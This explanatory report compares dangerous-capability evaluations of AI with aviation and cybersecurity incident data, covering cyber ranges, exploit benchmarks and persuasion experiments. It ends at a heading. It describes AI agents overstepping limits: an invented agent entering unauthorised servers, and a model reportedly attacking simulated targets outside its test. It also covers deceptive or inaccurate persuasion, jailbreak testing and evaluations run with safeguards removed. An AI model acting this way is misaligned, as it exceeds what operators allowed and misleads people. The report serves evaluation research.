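# Measuring dangerous AI capabilities, compared with accident data in aviation and incident data in cybersecurity

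## What is being measured, and what a safety statistic is

AI developers and government institutes test AI systems for dangerous abilities, usually before public release. These tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, measure what a system could do, such as break into a company's computer network or shift people's political views in conversation. Aviation authorities instead measure how often accidents happen, dividing the year's total by the number of flights or flight hours. Cybersecurity also has records of actual attacks, but they are less complete.

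A test score can look like a crude substitute for an accident rate. Whether the methods for measuring dangerous AI capabilities are rudimentary, and by what standard, depends partly on how we define a few terms that people in the field use in competing senses.

### The terms, in one invented example

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can run commands on a computer by itself. The agent looks after the office networks of dental practices by installing updates, checking backups and resetting passwords. All figures in this example are made up.

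*Capability* is what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Before the launch, testers tell the agent to break into 20 practice networks. They write careful instructions, give it hacking software and let it try each network several times. It gets into 12. A single break-in proves that the agent can do it, but other testers or tools might have got it into the remaining 8. As a real case of an ability that went unnoticed, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) cites GPT-3, an early language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when the prompt led it to reason step by step.

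*Propensity* is how often a system does something without being asked. Suppose the testers now give the agent 10,000 ordinary maintenance jobs, and in 4 of them it enters a machine it wasn't authorised to enter, perhaps because that was the quickest way to finish an update. The same agent then breaks in 60% of the time when asked and 0.04% of the time when not asked. Shevlane and colleagues call tests of propensity alignment evaluations. They expect these to be harder to build than capability tests, because good behaviour in one setting, such as a dental practice, is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, such as a hospital.

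*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the tools they already had. For example, if 5 of 100 volunteers with no hacking experience get into a practice network using only the web, and 15 of another 100 succeed when they also have an AI agent, the uplift is 10 percentage points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes this design and some ways it can go wrong. Search engines now have AI built in, and volunteers in the web-only group can open a commercial AI tool at home. If 20 of them used AI and benefited as much as the group with the agent, about 7 of the 100 would succeed instead of 5, and the measured uplift would fall to 8 points even though the agent hadn't changed.

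The word "uplift" also has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists competing usages. The research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK government's institute ties it to what bad actors could do with a system. In a 2024 document, OpenAI used it to mean the difference between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no human.

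An *incident* is an event in use or in testing that caused harm or broke a set boundary. One day in March, while updating a practice's computers, the agent logs in to the billing company's server, which nobody told it to do, and knocks the server offline. Whether this event is counted depends on the definition used. The US government's definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from its standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA). It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use for AI, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The billing server event meets this definition. If a crooked customer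 had ordered the agent to do it, the event would not be a control incident, because somebody directed the agent, but it would still be a cybersecurity incident. If the agent had instead paid an invoice that nobody approved, that would be a control incident but perhaps not a cybersecurity one.

Publications differ on what counts as incident reporting. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries advised on, describes it as documenting cases in which AI directly or indirectly caused harm. Shevlane and colleagues used the same phrase for developers telling one another about worrying test results, whether or not any harm had occurred.

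A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In April the agent writes a command that would log it in to the billing server, and a filter blocks the command before it runs. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an occurrence that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which they print for comparison, includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system or threaten to violate a security policy. The blocked login could therefore count as a near miss in AI data and a full incident in cybersecurity data, which matters when comparing the two.

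*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which something could have gone wrong, and a *rate* is the count divided by the exposure. In its first year the agent does 2 million jobs, and the company records 6 incidents and 40 near misses. The incident rate is therefore 3 per million jobs. The propensity test found four unasked entries in 10,000 jobs, which would mean about 800 in 2 million, but the company recorded only 46 incidents and near misses combined. It's impossible to tell from the rate whether real jobs offered fewer temptations than the test jobs did or most of the 800 happened without anyone noticing.

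*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. If the 6 incidents cost $40,000 each on average, the expected loss is 12 cents per job. If one incident in a thousand would spread to a hospital group and cost $500 million, the expected loss rises to about $1.62 per job, and nearly all of it comes from a kind of event that would almost certainly not appear among 6 incidents. This is the main argument for testing capabilities. The harms that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind involve tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nobody wants to wait for such harms to happen in order to measure their rate.

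### A count without exposure, a score without outcomes

A rival firm's agent had 30 incidents in the same year, five times as many. But it did 20 million jobs, so its rate is 1.5 per million, half the first agent's. A newspaper with only the counts would rank the two in the wrong order. Trends in counts mislead in the same way. If the first agent's incidents double to 12 in the second year while its jobs grow to 8 million, its rate has halved.

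The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. If the rival's jobs take 3 minutes and the first agent's take 30, each product worked a million hours in the first year, and the rival's incident rate per hour is five times the first agent's. Both units are valid, since a practice that pays by the job has reason to care about the rate per job, and one that leaves the agent running all day about the rate per hour. A clean record may be very weak evidence of safety. A newcomer with no incidents in 1,000 jobs could, at the usual 95% confidence, still have a true rate as high as about 3 per thousand (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials), which is a thousand times the first agent's.

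Scores have the opposite problem. In the uplift trial, amateurs' success rate rose from 5% to 15% with the agent, but estimating how many dental practices will suffer a break-in next year also requires a base rate, which is how often break-ins happen without the agent. If 1,000 amateurs already try once each per year, the base rate is 50 break-ins a year.

| What happens after the launch | Attempts | Share that succeed | Break-ins a year |
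|---|---|---|---|
| No agent (base rate) | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Only 20 of the amateurs use it | 1,000 | 15% for those 20, 5% for the rest | 52 |
| All of them use it | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| All use it, and it attracts 2,000 more | 3,000 | 15% | 450 |
| All use it, and the practices use it to close security holes | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

The test result is the same in every row that includes the agent. The rows differ in who adopts the tool, how many newcomers it attracts and what the defenders do, none of which a test of the agent alone measures. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers state the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies. Calculating marginal risk, which is the difference between the first row and the others, requires a base rate.

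### How a dangerous capability evaluation runs

Testers begin with a threat scenario that specifies who would harm whom, and how. In the cyber case, an amateur criminal might use the agent to lock a practice's patient files and demand a ransom. In the persuasion case, a government might run thousands of chats with another country's voters before an election. Shevlane and colleagues include both cyber-offence and persuasion in their list of nine dangerous capabilities. Cyber-offence covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, acting sensibly once inside a network, and evading detection. Persuasion includes shaping people's beliefs, even when the beliefs promoted are false, and getting people to do things they otherwise would not.

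Testers cannot stage the whole scenario, so they choose a part of it that they can run safely. For the ransom attack, this may be a task in which the system attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. For the election, it may be a conversation with volunteers who state their opinion before and after. The test is always less realistic than the full scenario. For example, the cyber range has no police, and the volunteers have agreed to sit through the conversation.

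The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a system's best performance. It can change the result a great deal. The dental agent might get into 4 of the 20 networks with a one-line instruction, and into 12 after the testers have worked on it for a week. Safeguards interfere with elicitation, because a system that refuses to attack anything reveals little about whether it could. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give US government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A score from such a version measures capabilities that ordinary customers can't use unless they find a way around the safeguards.

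Scoring may be automatic (did the agent retrieve the hidden file?) or may need human judges. Shevlane and colleagues ask for tasks that run from easy to very hard, so that testers can see when a system is approaching a danger point. Once most systems get nearly full marks on a test, testers can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

The last part is a threshold, a result at which the developer has said beforehand that it will do something, such as restrict access or delay the release. The company with the dental agent might have set its threshold at 10 networks out of 20. Such a number is hard to justify, and Bengio and colleagues find that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk is acceptable.

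These steps deliberately don't estimate how likely anyone is to attempt the harm. Shevlane and colleagues propose to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Evaluators therefore assume the attempt, whereas accident statistics count events that have already happened.

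### Who does the testing

Developers run most of these tests on their own systems. They have the deepest access and know the design best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside researchers and private evaluators work with whatever access a developer grants. The two government bodies most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called CAISI until it was renamed CAISSI in 2026. According to Edwards, the US centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

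CAISSI works through voluntary agreements. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the center concentrates on. The page does not list political persuasion by American systems, but it mentions malign foreign influence through adversaries' systems.

Private firms also build tests for governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests, and their scores then overstate their ability.

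### Where the tests came from

Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is a young field. In early 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and gather resources, before either model was widely released. The team also used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. OpenAI and its outside testers tried GPT-4 on cyber operations, and Google DeepMind was building "Make-me-say", a game in which a model had to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from the large AI companies, universities and non-profits, described these efforts and argued for making them routine. In 2024 Mary Phuong, who had led the "Make-me-say" project, and her colleagues ran an early full set of evaluations on Google's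 Gemini models. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, lists the areas they covered as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By 2026 companies and governments were basing release decisions partly on such tests.

### Rudimentary by what standard?

The people who develop methods for measuring dangerous capabilities describe them as immature. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called them "in the early stages of development" and said that tests should ideally work the same way on every model and strongly indicate whether it has a dangerous capability. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST released its draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven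 Uplift*, on 24 November 2026, with comments open until February 2027.

These judgements are about measurement practice, specifically whether two laboratories testing the same system would get the same answer, and whether that answer is valid, meaning that the test measures what people use it to show. Better methods could meet that standard without producing an accident rate. Aviation safety statistics record outcomes relative to exposure, such as accidents per flight. No pre-release test can provide such a record, because there has been no exposure yet. A new type of airliner has no accident rate before it enters service either. Its makers and regulators rely on tests, much as AI developers do, and the record builds up once it flies. Judging safety measurement for AI therefore involves assessing both how good the tests are and whether anyone is recording outcomes after release.

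## Testing whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks

The ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test than most dangerous capabilities because a computer can check the result. Choosing the task is harder. Testers can run a short puzzle hundreds of times, but it only slightly resembles a real attack. A realistic network may take months to build and provides only one scenario.

UK AISI has made its tests of cyber capabilities more realistic since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes how the institute first questioned models in a chat window, then set them hacking puzzles, and later tested them on simulated company networks. Two years before that evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

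### Question sets and puzzles

The least realistic test is a set of questions. A typical item shows a few lines of faulty code and asks which of four changes would make it safe, and the score is the share of correct answers. Question sets cost very little to run, and every model gets the same items. But they test only security knowledge. The model never operates a computer, so the score doesn't show whether it would respond to a failed command by trying another. The test also has no target, defender or risk of discovery. A very low score is still useful, since a model that can't identify common faults is unlikely to exploit them.

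Capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs) come from human hacking contests. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program or website that has a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. AISI's puzzles have four levels of difficulty, from puzzles for technical people who aren't security specialists to puzzles for experts. AISI lets each model try several times and reports the average success rate. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at expert-level puzzles 73% of the time.

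A solver knows that the puzzle has a solution, while a real intruder may spend days on a system that has no usable weakness. Each puzzle also tests one skill in isolation. Nobody monitors the target, so a solution that would set off alarms at a real company usually earns the same score as one that would go unnoticed.

Some testers do include stealth. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's report on the model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, covers 22 short tasks in three areas, including evasion. Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Counting a single success is a reasonable way to score capability if an attacker can keep trying, but the average success rate is a better guide where the first failed attempt would alert the defender.

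### Exploiting and finding flaws in real software

Puzzle-makers deliberately put security flaws in their puzzles. In a more realistic test, the model has to either exploit a known flaw in real software or find a new one.

ExploitBench measures whether an AI model can develop a complete working exploit for a vulnerability it is given, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw or reach a machine that has it, and there is no security team to stop it. The British and American government institutes used the test together on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026.

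Another drawback of testing with known flaws is that a model may have read about them in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary that gives OpenAI's benchmark figures second-hand, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. Astra may have remembered the older flaws, or the newer ones may simply be harder to exploit, and the two ExploitBench scores aren't enough to tell which. Either way, the 39.0% score is the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw, while the 100% score is more relevant to an organisation that is years behind on its updates.

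Finding a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, called a zero-day, is a harder task and one that no model can do from memory. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets this task on real software and hardware. Irregular compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Irregular's difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
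| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better than Sol at every level except Elite. But the difficulty labels don't reliably predict how well these models do. Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. It would therefore be risky to infer from the zeros that Elite challenges are far beyond Astra's abilities, or from the 39% that Astra can solve every easier challenge.

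Even with a zero-day, an attacker still has to find a victim who uses the flawed software, reach the vulnerable machine, and get from there to something worth stealing or breaking. Testers need a network to measure whether an AI system can carry out those steps.

### Cyber ranges

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to move from machine to machine, gathering login details, until it can take data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and gives a model credit for each one it reaches. The model can use a standard set of security-testing tools and up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and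 write.

Partial credit matters because without it, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero on the range. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, never finished the attack but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32.

AISI has since published results on two other ranges. Cooling Tower includes an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is a company network with much stronger security. The figures below count only runs in which the model completed the whole attack.

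| Range | Results published | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
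| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development, and the newer checkpoint had the same name as the one AISI had tested weeks earlier. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. Each checkpoint had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so chance could account for the difference between 3 and 6. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

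Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Results on The Last Ones partly support them, as GPT-5.5 did as well as the April version of Mythos Preview. This is evidence against Mythos Preview being unique, but the model could still be dangerous, because both companies may have built a system that can take over a weakly defended network.

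The Last Ones is weakly defended. It has no security staff and little of the defensive software that companies normally run. Models are not penalised for actions that would trigger alerts, so they can make a thousand easily detected attempts where a real intruder might get only a few. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, vulnerable company networks to which the attacker already has access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

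### Zero Energy, a range with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike in The Last Ones, nobody had deliberately built an attack route into Zero Energy. AISI didn't know beforehand whether a successful attack was possible.

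The models were given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior on its earlier ranges and had expected Zero Energy to withstand attacks for much longer.

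Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company with the same security policies. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as calling this starting position "assumed compromise". The models still had no logins, but the results can't show whether they would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

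Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but it had no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts and responds to them) and no AI system doing that job. Such a team would have had 15 hours to notice a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, and nearly two days to notice one of GPT-6 Astra. It is unknown how many of the 23 successful runs a good team would have stopped. This is the largest gap in the evidence from ranges. AISI had said in April that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

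AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance, and AISI tested none of these. But the success rate is not a floor for attacks on companies, because live defenders could lower it.

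Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Real networks vary far more than cyber ranges do. Most also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked, and have equipment accumulated over years and users who make mistakes. Some of these differences would help an attacker, while others would get in the way.

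### The length of task a model can complete

AISI also expresses cyber capability as a length of time, called the time horizon. It calculates this from its short, self-contained tasks, not its ranges, so the measure is no more realistic than those tasks. However, it lets AISI compare models from different years on one scale.

A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025.

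METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering, fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the expert's time for the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* is how sharply success falls each time the length doubles. Setting the probability of success to 0.8 gives log₂ t = log₂ h − 1.39/β. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and *β* is 0.7, its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. A headline figure at 50% can therefore be several times longer than one at 80% for the same model, which makes the model sound more capable.

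AISI next fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by nearly 6 in a year. AISI then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each substantially exceeded both trends, and that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

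Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six AISI tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend line, but it would have to have been very far below to explain the whole difference.

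Other groups get similar rates from different tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024 from METR's results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus, working with ten professional security experts, estimated 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. AISI's own February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

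The length of the horizon is much less certain than the direction in which it is changing. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it can't tell how quickly the best models would begin to fail on longer ones. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. This limit makes the result understate what the newest models can do, but without it they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Like the puzzles, the tasks have no defenders, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can spend 8 hours inside a company's network unnoticed.

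### Power stations, water plants and factories

An industrial control system runs physical equipment. Its controllers, which are small dedicated computers, read sensors and then open valves, start pumps or cut power. Engineers call this operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* gives examples from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, including electricity, production lines, heating and refrigeration.

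The equipment that runs power plants and water systems is often old. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the energy sector has many systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, and that older operational systems can be hard to update or unable to run modern security controls. An office can restart its computers overnight to install a fix, but a plant that runs continuously may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. Operators also can't always disconnect infected equipment as an office would, because disconnecting a pump may cut off the water.

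The controllers' age and weak protection help an attacker who reaches them, but causing a particular kind of physical damage still requires knowledge of the process, such as which valve matters and at what pressure. Many plants also have mechanical safety devices that no computer can override. A model might therefore be good at breaking into a utility's office computers but poor at disrupting its plant, or the reverse.

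Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's Cooling Tower range, a public test, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed the test in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections that lead to the industrial part. AISI pointed out that the failure didn't necessarily show any weakness at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the attack three times in May, which is better evidence because it had to get through the whole chain. These successes still come from one model on one small simulated site with no defenders.

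A more realistic test connects real controllers to a simulated plant, as national laboratories do in research on industrial security. This can show whether a controller accepts a harmful command and what the simulated process does next. But it leaves out important parts of a real attack. A plant's operators may see a strange reading and switch to manual control. Each site has its own wiring and undocumented repairs, so an attack that succeeds at one may not work at another. No one can safely test how a failure would spread from a real power station to the hospitals and water pumps that depend on it.

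Official warnings about infrastructure are based on more than these tests. In November 2026 the NCSC said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). The reasons given by the NCSC's Richard Horne included the intentions of hostile states and decades of "doing tech on the cheap", neither of which a cyber range measures.

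### How scores become High or Critical

Developers use these results to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels and the safeguards for each. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at this level.

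A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it meets either of two tests, which OpenAI restated in August 2026. The first is whether it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is whether it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

Neither test has a numerical threshold. Assessors use scores from ExploitBench or a cyber range to inform their judgement, but no score automatically makes a model Critical. Two competent assessors could disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened".

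In August, OpenAI said that preliminary evaluations of the forthcoming Astra were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and in September it rated the model Critical. Benchmark results from around that time provide stronger evidence for the second definition of Critical, which concerns complete attacks, than for the first, which concerns zero-days. In Irregular's zero-day tests, Astra improved greatly on real software and hardware but failed most of the Hard challenges and all of the Elite ones. These results don't demonstrate zero-days of every severity in many hardened systems. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan an operation, adapt and recover from setbacks. Astra's average success rate there was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, but the test is private and the percentage doesn't show how hardened the targets were or how new the strategies were.

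Zero Energy fits the second definition much better. The network was hardened, and the models received only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. Constantin reports that AISI considered the results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But AISI published them in December, three months after OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra on weaker public evidence. A developer that waited for evidence this strong would risk releasing a Critical model with safeguards meant for a High one.

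OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusal rates and cyber range results don't measure a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do unasked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined this and found that Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside the test it had been given.

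A developer's safeguards also protect only against misuse of that developer's model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its refusals. AISI found that such models had trailed the frontier in cyber capability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. Haigh estimates the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Zero Energy's results with the safeguards off overstate what Astra's ordinary customers can do today. If Haigh is right, those results will fairly describe what anyone with enough computing power can do by the end of 2027.

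## Testing whether AI systems can change political beliefs

To find out whether an AI system has changed people's minds, researchers have to ask them what they think, whereas a computer can confirm that a system has broken into a simulated network. People's answers drift even when nobody has tried to influence them, so persuasion tests need many participants and a comparison group, as medical trials do. These tests are slow and expensive, but they measure an effect on real people.

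### The standard experiment

A participant reads a political statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them either to a conversation with an AI system that has instructions to argue for the statement, or to a control group. People in the control group have no conversation, or they chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate:

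effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose ratings rise from 45 to 58 in the persuasion group and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The effect is 11 percentage points, not 13, because ratings rose by 2 points even without persuasion.

An effect of 11 points could mean that everyone moved 11 points, or that 11 people in 100 went from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't move. In the first case, very few votes might change if most people started far from the middle, so the effect shouldn't be read as 11% of people changing sides.

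Weeks or months later, the researchers ask the participants to rate the statement again. Some never reply, and they may differ from those who do. Careful researchers therefore check whether the result would still hold if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original view.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or intends by communicating with them. *Deception* means deliberately leading someone to a false belief, which a speaker can do with true statements. *Manipulation* has no agreed definition, but most involve bypassing a person's judgement, for example by exploiting a fear or hiding who is behind the message.

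In an invented example, a voter is undecided about a referendum on a new tram line. A chatbot tells her, correctly, that the line would shorten the average commute by 12 minutes and that central government would pay most of the cost. It doesn't mention that two similar cities abandoned their tram lines half built. She decides to vote yes.

She may now have better reasons for her vote than she had before, but the chatbot may also have misled her. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author on two of the studies below, as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, argues that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. By that standard, whether the chatbot did any harm depends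 partly on whether the voter also hears from the tram's opponents.

The standard experiment measures how much people's beliefs changed, so it would record the same effect if the chatbot had invented the 12-minute figure. Researchers have to check separately whether the claims were true. It is even harder to score whether the influence was fair, which a developer would need to know to limit manipulation without suppressing good arguments.

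### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from UK AISI and several universities ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers' views by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people's views by 3.6 points more.

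The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made the effect larger. The table below uses "post-training" for the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (open models) | 2.3 |
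| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row is surprising, given how much the public has worried about AI tailoring propaganda to individuals. The gain never exceeded 1 point, whether the researchers put personal details in the prompt or used them in training. Telling the AI to use storytelling or appeal to values also increased persuasion less than telling it to supply facts.

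Elicitation matters here as much as it does in cyber tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, moved people about 6 points in its ordinary form and about 9 with the reply-picking method, which put it level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. A developer who tests a model with one plain prompt will therefore underestimate what a determined campaign could do with it.

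More persuasive set-ups also produced less accurate claims. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals' ratings, judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it judged 62% of claims accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and evidence, and 78% when it wasn't. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

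The false claims may not be what persuaded people. The researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation is that a model made to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, making models more truthful would protect listeners from false beliefs but might not make the models less persuasive.

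### Voters in three countries

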